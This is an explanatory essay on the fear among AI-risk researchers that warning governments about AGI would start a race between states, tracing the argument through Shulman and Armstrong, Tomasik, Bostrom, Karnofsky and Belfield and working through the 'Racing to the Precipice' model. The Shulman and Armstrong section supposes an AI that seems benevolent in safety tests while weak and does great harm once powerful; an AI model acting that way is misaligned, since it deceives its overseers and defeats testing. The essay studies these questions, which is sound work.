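# The fear that alerting governments to AGI would start a race between states

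## The argument, step by step

From about 2008 to 2022, before catastrophic risk from advanced AI was a mainstream subject, some of the researchers and institutes studying it were uneasy about explaining it to governments. They expected national security officials to take the warning as news of a powerful weapon and respond with a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Rival states would then follow. The race fear is the claim that telling governments how valuable advanced AI could be would start a race between state programmes.

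AI can endanger a whole country only if it is very powerful, so an official who believes the warning also learns that the technology would be very valuable to whoever controlled it. A writer can emphasize the danger or the power, but can hardly leave either out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faced this problem in a series of essays on the blog Cold Takes, where he argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. He thought readers needed to understand that AI might be a huge deal, and soon, to follow the rest of the argument, but he was nervous about spreading that idea. So he used "century" in the title, a time frame meant to be less exciting to the kind of reader who worried him more. The essays introduced misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) before they discussed dates, and Karnofsky accepted podcast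 invitations but did not seek them. He did not claim to have got all the tradeoffs right.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though its exact definition is disputed. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) used no common definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the RAND think tank and the University of Pennsylvania. Most of their definitions describe a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person and with some autonomy. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the term a contested and high-stakes label and points to the legal and public-relations struggles over who has reached AGI. The fear of a race depends less on the exact definition than on whether officials believe that something like AGI is coming.

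Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, and it would probably do different things for a state than AGI would. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a country might profit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case others could keep up by doing the same. The case is clearer that superintelligence could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating rivals may take much more than the ability to destroy them, since the winner might also have to be safe from retaliation. Katzke and Futerman accordingly say that a state's military capability would have to leap ahead faster than rivals could match, and that the leap would have to undermine the rivals' nuclear deterrents.

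In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) uses the term "security dilemma" for a common problem in international politics. The steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, which gives them a reason to respond in kind, even if nobody wants a conflict. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off.

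An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides such risks into types, two of which are relevant to the race fear. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is enough for a capable party to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea that is already public. Bostrom thinks repeating public ideas can do further harm because it makes them more salient. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because secrecy suggests there is something worth having. So even someone who fully accepts the race fear has reason to think that silence about AGI carries risks.

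A state-led race is a contest in which governments fund, direct or own the effort to reach AGI before a rival state. It differs from a contest between companies, even if those companies are based in rival countries and encouraged by their governments. Writers often say "the AI race" without specifying which contest they mean. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI is between mostly American companies, and that the story of a race between the United States and China began as a fiction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that a race to AGI was under way, but grants that the rhetoric had moved in that direction. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited by Kreps and colleagues, count five races between the United States and China alone. A government can also want a general lead in technology without trying to build superintelligence first,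 and Katzke and Futerman took that to be the dominant view in American politics at the end of 2024.

A race between governments is not obviously worse than one between companies. Governments might go to war, which companies cannot do. But Brian Tomasik wrote in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, because so many firms might be unable to coordinate at all.

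### Five claims

The race fear reads as one thought, but it is a chain of five claims:

1. Officials would learn of AGI's strategic value mainly from the people who warn of it.
2. They would hear a prize to win more than a danger to avoid.
3. They would start a large state programme to build it.
4. Rival states would see that programme and respond.
5. The race would cut the time and care given to safety.

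The argument for keeping quiet needs all of these steps, or nearly all. If officials learned about AGI from the companies building it, a race might follow just as the researchers feared, but the warnings would have done little to cause it. Or officials might see AGI as a prize, as the researchers expected, but leave private firms to win it instead of racing for it themselves.

The fear of premature regulation also leads to the advice to say little to governments, and people easily confuse it with the race fear. The worry is that legislators would write rules before anyone understood the technology, and that the rules would stay in force after they stopped being useful. People with this worry expect governments to slow AI development, while those who fear a race expect governments to speed it up. A law requiring developers to get a licence before training a large model would support the worry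 about regulation and would, if anything, be evidence against the race fear.

The other worry is that governments are incompetent. This conflicts with the race fear, because a state too clumsy to understand AI is unlikely to run a crash programme in it. Tomasik wrote that the US government as a whole was "fairly slow and incompetent" with computers, but that some of its agencies were at the cutting edge and it had a strong record of technical breakthroughs when it really tried. Tomasik also thought that governments might botch the job by failing to see the risks. Incompetence therefore makes a government less likely to start a large programme, but more likely to be careless if it does.

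### How officials would learn, and what they would hear

Dates can partly test the claim that officials learn about AGI's importance from AI-risk researchers. The claim would gain support if officials credited those researchers in hearings, memos and speeches when explaining what AGI means for national power, or if official interest rose only after the warnings. Interest that came earlier, or from elsewhere, would count against it. Officials did have other sources. Tomasik doubted that anyone could contain the basic idea, since governments and even popular films already had it. Companies also had their own reasons to talk to officials. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, prepared talking points for Senate testimony in 2018 that described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would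 strengthen Chinese ones. Working products may also persuade officials more than any memo.

Dates alone will not settle the question, though, because of attention hazards. An official may have known of an idea for years and done nothing until somebody made it vivid. Officials may also hear a claim without believing it. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports a policy adviser's impression from June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe AI companies that said outright they were working on superintelligence. The useful evidence is therefore about when officials began to act as though AGI were real, and who had convinced them.

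Karnofsky gives the fullest reasons for expecting governments to see AGI as a prize in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, which contrasts a "caution" frame, the worry that haste will end badly for everyone, with a "competition" frame, the worry about who gets to AGI first. Karnofsky expected the competition frame to win by default. He argued that people would rather help the good side beat the bad side than avoid an impersonal accident, and that they are overconfident about which side is good. Speeding up one's own country's AI is also lucrative and exciting, which restraint seldom is. People find it easy to fear a hostile country pulling ahead, while misaligned AI sounds to many of them like *The Terminator*. These are plausible guesses about psychology, with no study of officials behind them. Karnofsky put serious weight on both frames.

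We can test the claim by looking at what governments did after hearing that AGI would be both powerful and dangerous. It would support the claim if they spent money and issued orders to get ahead, and either forgot the danger or treated it as a reason to hurry. It would count against the claim if they required safety tests, funded research on control, or held talks with rivals. Slogans are weaker evidence than they look because, according to the same website, policymakers who talk of winning the race may only have better chatbots in mind. Many governments will presumably do some of each, so the most informative cases are those in which safety and speed conflict and officials have to choose between them.

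An official who learns about AGI from a company trying to sell it hears mostly about the prize. If a researcher then warns the official, the official already knows about the prize, and the new information is the danger. So the less officials depend on researchers to learn about AGI, the less harm a warning can do and the more likely it is to do some good.

### What states would do

Tomasik thought it unlikely that the militaries of powerful countries would let AI research "proceed in private indefinitely". He predicted that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, unless it was already secretly ahead of them. He thought this might not happen if AI improved so suddenly that no government had time to react, if the developers stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country where nobody could take them over.

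A large state programme clearly exists when a government pays for, runs or owns an effort whose stated purpose is to build AGI, and clearly doesn't when a government plainly understands the stakes but leaves the work to companies year after year. Many policies fall between these cases. Export controls hold a rival back without building anything, a military contract may only buy what a company has already made, and a subsidy for chip factories serves many industries. Each of these is evidence that a government treats AI as strategic, but that falls short of a national AGI project. Katzke and Futerman judge that a project of the necessary scale would probably be impossible to hide, so a lack of visible signs is fair evidence, though not proof, that there isn't one.

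The next step is that rivals respond, which they could do in several ways. A rival that sees an AGI programme might start its own. It might instead try to stop the first one. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state facing a decisive disadvantage could rationally prefer a limited attack, perhaps by cyber means, on the other side's data centres and chip plants. The rival might also propose a treaty or do nothing. Only the first response leads to the race that the researchers feared, and only if the rival's programme begins or grows because of the other one. A programme that follows a plan drawn up years before, or responds to some other grievance, does not support the claim.

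According to Jervis, how likely a state is to copy a rival depends on how vulnerable its leaders feel, which can differ from how vulnerable it is. Leaders who think their state could survive defeat can wait to see what the other side does, but those who think defeat would be final act at the first ambiguous sign. American officials and scientists split along this line over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a margin to let the Soviet Union take a lead. People who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to see losing a race for it as final than people who do not.

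A state can race even when its rivals are not racing. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the United States sprinted twice, for the atomic bomb and for long-range missiles, against rivals who had decided not to. Talk of a race may be enough to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assess the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. A set of Cambridge essays from June 2026 warns that the framing is powerful because it can become self-fulfilling, as Computer Weekly reported in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. For the test, this means that speeches about a rival's programme do not prove that it exists, though they may later prompt the rival to start one.

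### What a race would do to safety

The last claim has the most support among people who study AI risk, at least in its general form. A team that skimps on precautions may improve its odds of winning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" among its risks and defines them as a race between developers or "state-like actors" that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

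That definition combines the two contests that the test has to separate. In the collection from RAND and Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage argues that companies were already cutting corners under commercial pressure in 2025. If so, hasty releases don't show that states are racing. Better evidence would be a government that shortened tests, waived safety rules or released a system with known faults, and cited a foreign rival as the reason. A government that took charge and slowed development would be evidence against the claim. Tomasik thought this possible because governments that recognised the problem might be able to impose moratoria on private developers.

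There are also theoretical doubts. Bostrom has given as one reason to fear races that rival teams would share less of what they knew about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would also share less about making it more capable, so the net effect was unclear. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a mathematical study, finds that competitors who learn each other's strength may relax if the gap is wide and cut corners if it is narrow. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, argues that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because the danger lies in a long period when no state knows what its rivals have. But Kreps is concerned with miscalculation between states, and a race could in principle lower that risk while leaving less time to find out whether the AI does what its makers intended.

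## How AI-risk researchers came to fear alerting governments, 2008–2022

The written record of the fear that alerting governments would start a race is short, and most of the people who contributed to it were arguing against the fear or writing mainly about something else. The earliest writers asked what states would do once they believed in AGI, but said little about who should alert them.

### An "AI Manhattan Project"

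In July 2009 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong presented the paper *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design their own successors, which design better ones in turn. By 2011 Shulman was at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That year he and Armstrong set out in an extended abstract why states might race to start an intelligence explosion.

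Shulman and Armstrong were thinking mainly of how AI could speed up invention. Drones and other automated weapons concerned them less, since a country that lags slightly in those can still deter an attack with the nuclear weapons it already has. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to set off an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind could then end up many generations behind in technology, perhaps far enough for the leader to disarm them safely even if they had nuclear weapons. A lead of some months was plausible, since the first five nuclear powers had tested their first bombs years apart.

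Shulman and Armstrong expected this race to be more dangerous than the nuclear one, because merely developing the technology could cause a catastrophe. An AI system might seem benevolent in safety tests while it was weak, then do great harm once it was powerful. They thought people could very probably avoid such accidents with plenty of time and one careful, centralised effort, but a race might allow neither. The winner would get the benefits of coming first, while everyone would share the risk of an accident. The states least worried about that risk would tend to pull ahead.

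The argument did not advise keeping governments uninformed. It begins at the point where states "take AI potential seriously" and goes on to discuss arms control, which governments cannot negotiate without knowing what they are controlling. Shulman and Armstrong did warn that a treaty would be hard to enforce. Bomb-makers need rare materials and large equipment, whereas AI researchers need only skill and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member state. A state that cheated and won the race could then ignore the sanctions. Below the abstract, a reader asked whether a corporate arms race should be considered too.

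In a footnote to *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described discussing these issues with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would create AI first. Chalmers thought one might even expect an arms race "once the potential consequences of an intelligence explosion are registered". By this reasoning, AI smarter than people would be a risk to the American government, but Chinese AI of that kind would be a far greater one. Tomasik later quoted the footnote in full.

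This is the closest thing from the period to a test of how officials would react to the warning. A military audience considered the danger and immediately thought of the competition. But it was one conversation about a hypothetical, among people who would not have made the decision. They agreed only that their government would not stop AI, and nobody in the footnote's account proposed that it hurry to build it.

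### The friend's warning

The clearest statement of the race fear from these years comes second-hand, in Tomasik's essay on AI arms races, which he wrote in December 2013 and revised until 2016. He reports that a friend thought it might be better if the idea did not become too widely known, because governments might take it more seriously and start the race earlier. That would leave less time to prepare and to work on "friendly AI", as people then called AI designed to be safe for humanity.

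Tomasik was cautious at first, citing the "unilateralist's curse", a term from Bostrom and two colleagues. If any one of several people can release a piece of information, the decision in effect falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences, so even someone who thinks publication is harmless should wonder why the others have held back. Tomasik suggested that if open discussion did turn out to be too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation by citing the many other reasons for it. But Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking was "not too risky", and the essay gives five reasons of varying strength.

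One argument is that the basic idea is hard to contain because governments and filmgoers already know it. That would be a good reply to someone trying to keep the idea secret, but the friend worried that governments would take it *more seriously*. Officials can know about an idea without seeking money to pursue it. Bostrom calls the danger of drawing attention to a known idea an attention hazard. Tomasik also commented that the harm was unlikely to be disastrous because all of the material was already available somewhere, but this doesn't address that danger either.

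Tomasik also argued that governments cannot verify compliance with an agreement, or restrict a technology, unless they know what the technology is. This is hard to dispute, and it means that silence could only ever be temporary. But governments might not use the knowledge to make treaties, and the essay's own survey of arms control is discouraging. Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technological change that the United States wanted to pursue and could have pursued while the agreement lasted. John McGinnis, writing in 2010, thought that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. If they were right, the main benefit of telling governments was small.

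The argument from timing is better. Governments that think about AGI decades in advance can see that there is time for talks to work before they lose much ground, so they are less likely to panic, and in 2013 most AI research appeared to be public anyway. This counts against the friend's warning, because if silence only postpones the day when governments find out, they will find out when they have the least time to negotiate. But the argument depends on governments having decades to prepare. By 2016 Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance at 10% or more that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years.

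In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed another difficulty with starting early. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter about collaboration, he thought it was good to begin cooperating while nobody yet knew who would benefit most from AI, but hard to do so because the project did not yet seem important. If people believed an early warning, the project would seem more important, which supports Tomasik's view over the friend's. However, it is unclear whether anyone could have made such a warning believable in 2013.

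Tomasik's weakest reason is that most people who analyse military arms races do not worry about discussing them in public. As Tomasik noted, those who do worry may be keeping quiet. Arms-race analysts also tend to discuss weapons that governments already have. There may even be a case of the kind the friend feared. A reader who commented on *Are you really in a race?* wrote that Japan's biological weapons programme before the Second World War "supposedly" began because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, and the Japanese assumed that the West had programmes of its own. A forum comment is weak evidence for this claim.

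Finally, Tomasik thought that arms-race scenarios made the need for global governance clearer than vague appeals to harmony did. But the West Point group discussed much the same scenario and came away expecting their country to press on. Such scenarios can persuade some people to cooperate and others to try to win.

The five reasons make a decent case against silence as a lasting policy, but a weaker case that speaking is safe. Tomasik did not claim much more than that. Tomasik put the possible gains and losses from a misjudgement at roughly the same size, and remained open to persuasion. Tomasik also mentioned a danger that the friend had not, that private developers might "step on the gas pedal" too if governments came to take AI races seriously.

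### Worried about races, and talking to governments

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to many more readers. It describes the kind of race that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modelled mathematically, in which several teams are close to success, the first to succeed will gain a great deal, and all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances. Bostrom proposed collaboration, which he hoped would slow progress, reduce the damage from conflict and let teams share ideas about safety. He considered an international project, perhaps one that worked in almost complete isolation from the rest of the world for security. Anyone setting up such a project would probably have to tell governments what it was for.

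The reading group reproduced Miles Brundage's comments on the chapter. Brundage held that AI was already in an arms race, because arms races are everywhere in a capitalist economy, and that they can come from competition between firms, national security research or a mixture of the two. On that view, keeping quiet around officials would have done nothing about the commercial competition. In 2015, the group's notes still listed open questions for future research, including how likely major governments were to monitor, shut down or nationalise a serious AGI project, and how much advance warning policymakers would have. People who feared that alerting governments would start a race were assuming answers to both.

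Bostrom returned to races in 2017 with *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where his concern was the spread of technical knowledge. He argued that publishing source code and research would leave more developers close to the front at the end of a race. If making a finished system safe took another six months, a team that stopped to do that work in a tight race might lose its lead to a less careful one. The paper mentions national projects mainly alongside large corporations, as examples of big development groups that probably represent existing powers better than "a guy in a garage" would. Bostrom also noted that a reader who preferred governments, elites and ordinary people to control AI in proportion to their existing power might favour a future in which computing hardware mattered most, since governments can control it to some extent.

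In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky announced that the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of charitable work and research, would make risks from advanced AI a major priority. He warned that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good", and the harm he had in mind was bad regulation. Publicity about the risks could lead to crude media coverage and then to premature or counterproductive rules, which might slow down useful, low-risk systems or drive research underground or abroad. Publicity could also turn AI researchers who opposed such rules against the whole subject. Karnofsky mentioned racing once, when he wrote in a discussion of accidents that "institutions" racing to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions. He did not say that these institutions would be states, or that a warning would make them race.

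The worry affected how he thought about grants. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, he expected them to have an incentive to attract as much attention as they could. He also thought AI risk had already received so much attention that premature intervention was "a live risk". But he was interested in funding institutions that could advise on whether and when governments should step in, even if their advice for the foreseeable future was to do nothing. So a leading funder had reservations about publicity when the race fear was supposedly circulating, but the reason he gave was not the fear of a race.

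His colleague Daniel Dewey came closer to voicing this fear. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), said there was a strong chance of trouble "as influential actors start noticing" how much power AI might bring, such as preemptive conflict and arms races between governments or between companies. In this account, as in Chalmers's footnote, the trouble starts when powerful actors notice what AI could do. But a few minutes later Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was "interacting a lot with government groups", as well as with think tanks and companies. It aimed to build a profession of people who could work out what governments and other powerful actors should do as AI developed. Dewey admitted that nobody at Open Philanthropy was sure how to build this profession or where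 to find people with the right skills.

A year later Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published the paper on the dangers of race rhetoric discussed earlier. It shifted the concern from what governments were told about AI to how AI was described to them. If the harm comes from describing AI as a race, researchers can speak to governments freely as long as they describe it another way.

### How many people held the fear, and what it changed

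Tomasik reported in the 2013 essay never having heard anyone criticise people for talking too much about arms races in public, apart from the friend's one comment. This is a small piece of evidence from one person, but Tomasik was looking into the question.

Nine years later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed ten reasons people had given for not trying to slow AI, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). The first was that AI-risk researchers would mostly succeed in slowing down the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would build advanced AI first. Unlike the friend who gave the earlier warning, people who reason this way assume there is a race and fear losing it. Other reasons were that coordinating the whole world seemed wildly hard, that regulators would not understand advanced AI, and that the people building AI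 were friends and valuable allies. None of the ten was that telling governments about AGI would start a race between states. Grace noticed a "quasi-taboo" on the subject of slowing AI, but warned that this was one person's view of a large community and that things might be different in Washington.

First-hand accounts from 2023 support this. A long-time reader of LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, asked in a thread titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing to persuade the public and politicians. Many of the people who answered had been involved, and their most common explanation was that there had been hardly anyone to do the work. One who had been at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, recalled dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation and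 got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

Others remembered a theory about where AGI would come from. One wrote that in the early 2000s the usual scenario was "some bright guy building AI in his basement", because insight seemed to matter far more than resources, which left little reason to brief governments. Several mentioned a distaste for persuasion. According to one, people at MIRI and on LessWrong had resisted any marketing push, partly because they worried that a mass movement would harm the quality of their own thinking. In 2022 a contest for short arguments about AI risk caused an argument on the forum because it looked too much like political advocacy. The former colleague guessed that when Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute, was engaging with the United Nations, the prevailing opinion on LessWrong would have been that it was a "most likely useless waste of time".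 This low opinion of governments differs from the fear that they would act alarmingly fast on what they heard.

The race fear hardly comes up in the thread. Perhaps the closest is a comment that every new person in AI safety is a liability, and that wealthier or more powerful people can do more damage. One participant pointed out that an earlier attempt to act on the problem had sped up AI, but the example was OpenAI, a company rather than a government. *Our current big stupid*, a later post, also gives a social explanation: asking governments to outlaw dangerous AI had seemed "gauche".

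Some AI-risk researchers had been talking to governments all along. One participant in the 2023 thread had spent about a year and a half in Washington, knew ten to twenty people there whose work was motivated by AI policy, and had met perhaps a hundred. Most had started before 2022 and held ordinary jobs at think tanks or in government. The same participant saw "direct policy successes" in limiting China's supply of AI chips, which suggests that the people involved were not anxious to avoid stirring up rivalry. Another participant mentioned Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Oxford institute, co-chaired the task force behind the American government's 2016 AI strategic plan, and later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

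All this evidence is limited, because people who think a subject is dangerous to discuss are unlikely to publish essays about it. A researcher who decided in 2015 not to approach a senator, or whose friends talked them out of it, had no reason to write that down. So the lack of statements from the time is only weak evidence that few people had the fear. The 2023 thread is better evidence, because newspapers were covering the subject widely by then and staying quiet would have protected little. People in the thread could have named the fear of a race as their reason, but they gave others. Still, they were only the people who happened to answer a question on a forum, and may not have been representative.

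The fear was real, though its bluntest statement came after the period was over. Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argued that the people trying to slow AI had only ever accelerated it, and that the American government, once convinced of AI's importance, would develop it for military purposes. At least one person from the field responded that this was the belief they most wished the field had not held ten years earlier, because it might then have tried something else. The best documented change in behaviour is a milder one, the care Karnofsky took over how he publicised his essays on Cold Takes. No named person or institute is on record as having planned to brief officials and then called it off for fear of a race. It is therefore fair to conclude only that some AI-risk researchers held the fear and that it made a few of them more careful about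 publicity. The shortage of staff, the expectation of a sudden breakthrough by a small team and a general scorn for politics probably did more to keep the field away from governments.

### Experts who might call for the race themselves

In all of these texts, AI-risk researchers could do harm only by accident, by alerting someone else who would then race. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield suggested that researchers who had spent years warning about AI races might campaign for one themselves. At some point in the next few decades, they might come to believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that a dangerous opponent had a real chance of building AGI first, perhaps as little as one in ten. They would then call for a national sprint and go to work on it. A sprint that took the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year would cost about $84 billion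 a year.

Belfield thought the most likely sprint was an American project, perhaps with close allies, driven by fear of a Chinese one. Some AI-risk researchers were already saying that China had few people working on AI alignment and that it would be bad for an authoritarian state to control AGI, and Belfield saw the beginnings of such a project in these claims. Belfield disputed neither claim, but worried about what people might conclude from them if the Chinese project turned out not to exist. The sprint would then mainly speed up a dangerous technology, as Belfield thought the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up had done.

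Belfield's argument is partly about temperament. He quotes at length from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND in the late 1950s among very clever people who believed they understood the danger of nuclear war better than the generals or the president. In his first summer there, Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks. He and another young analyst did not bother with the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people in AI safety say the same about their own pensions. The sense of mission that makes someone warn the world about AGI could also make them want to build it first, if they came to believe a rival might do so.

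If Belfield was right, keeping quiet around officials would not help much, because they would be listening to experts who had changed their minds. Belfield advised finding out whether a rival was really sprinting before joining in. Leading researchers might stop publishing, or a government's spending and use of computing power might reveal the sprint. Belfield also told scientists to be suspicious when someone invoked secrecy, and to remember that a sprint might never start without their support and could not succeed without their labour.

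One reader of Belfield's essay suspected hindsight, arguing that when a murderous regime may be about to get a decisive weapon, doubting the evidence is not obviously the right response, because being wrong would do so much harm. Belfield agreed that the scientists' choices had been defensible given what they knew at the time, but added that the build-ups had continued after better information arrived. Another reader objected that both of the main cases supported the thesis, while examples of countries underestimating their rivals were mentioned only briefly and given no weight in the conclusions. Belfield granted that the essay could not show which mistake was more common, and described it as a cautionary tale for AI researchers to remember if they ever found themselves in the same position. A third reader thought the lesson already applied to companies, and that AGI labs should stop excusing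 their work by assuming that somebody else was probably even closer.

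## Why a state that believed in AGI might race, and what the models show

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. That was not enough time for the Americans to build a lead the Soviets couldn't close, because American scientists still worked at the ordinary speed of human research. A lead that short in AGI could matter far more, because AI could do research itself, including research on AI.

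### How months become generations

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a five-year lead at the old speed. A lead of about five months would be equivalent to the four-year head start the United States had over the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb.

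Shulman and Armstrong thought this accumulation could let the leader disarm a nuclear-armed rival, whereas a single generation of weapons seldom gives a decisive advantage over the previous one. They also thought the leader could keep its monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than it would have taken the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945. A state that distrusted its rivals with such power, or wanted the power for itself, would therefore push research forward. It would also want to control any system that could start an intelligence explosion, so by this reasoning the state would control the work as well as fund it.

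Besides doing research quickly, the leader would have to keep its methods secret. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 owed a great deal to spying on the Manhattan Project. A rival that stole the leading AI system, and had enough computers to run it, could start its own speed-up almost at once. The leader would also have to turn its discoveries into weapons. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even the most brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production, which AI may not speed up nearly as much as research. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

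These are good reasons to doubt that a few months' lead would let one country dominate the rest. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a state would race, because leaders who wrongly believed the first country to AGI would win everything would have the same motive to hurry as if they were right. But Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and a government that did so would have no reason to race for it.

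### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice* in 2013 to work out how much safety the competitors in such a race would give up. The journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016, and most researchers who have modeled AI races since then build on it or argue with it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

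A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. It gets 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

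The number µ sets how much ability counts compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions. If capabilities range up to 10, one point seldom changes the result, but if they range only up to 0.5, it can nearly always do so. As µ approaches zero, the teams end up taking no precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can therefore win with a safety level just under s − Δ, which is also roughly the payoff it can expect. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

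s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So if Δ/e is below 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only Δ/e, because a higher level would give the follower an incentive to cut corners and win. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose full safety.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.5 from losing to a leader that took every precaution, but nearly 0.6 from cutting its own safety to just under 0.6 and winning. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too. Once the leader's safety is down to 0.8, the follower would have to drop to 0.4 to win, which would give it no more than the 0.4 it can already expect from losing. The race settles there, with a 20% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could take every precaution.

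Both teams end up worse off. In the race with the narrow lead, the leader has an expected payoff of 0.2 and the follower 0.1. If both had stayed at full safety, the leader would still have won, and they would have got 1 and 0.5. Each would sign an agreement to stay at full safety if it could be sure the other would keep it.

### When ignorance is safer

The result that drew the most attention concerns what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases, in which teams know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or not even their own. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

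Teams are most careful when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Each team then has a 1 in n chance of winning. Cutting precautions makes a team slightly more likely to win, but it also makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), and the teams choose full safety if that comes to 1 or more. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, because it would hardly ever win by being careful. Two teams that know they are almost equally capable are also tempted to cut safety, because a small cut could decide the race.

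The table shows how large these effects are. It gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. Each row after the first changes one thing about the race in the first row.

| Race | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
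| Enmity raised to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ raised to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. But they show that the paper's conclusion, that more information means more danger, is too simple even for its own model. Total ignorance is safest in every row. Yet once teams know their own capabilities, telling them each other's makes the race safer in the first row and more dangerous in the last. When ability counts for a lot, a team that knows only its own strength cuts corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. A close match between two strong teams is more likely than a field of weak ones, and both strong teams cut corners if they know they are close.

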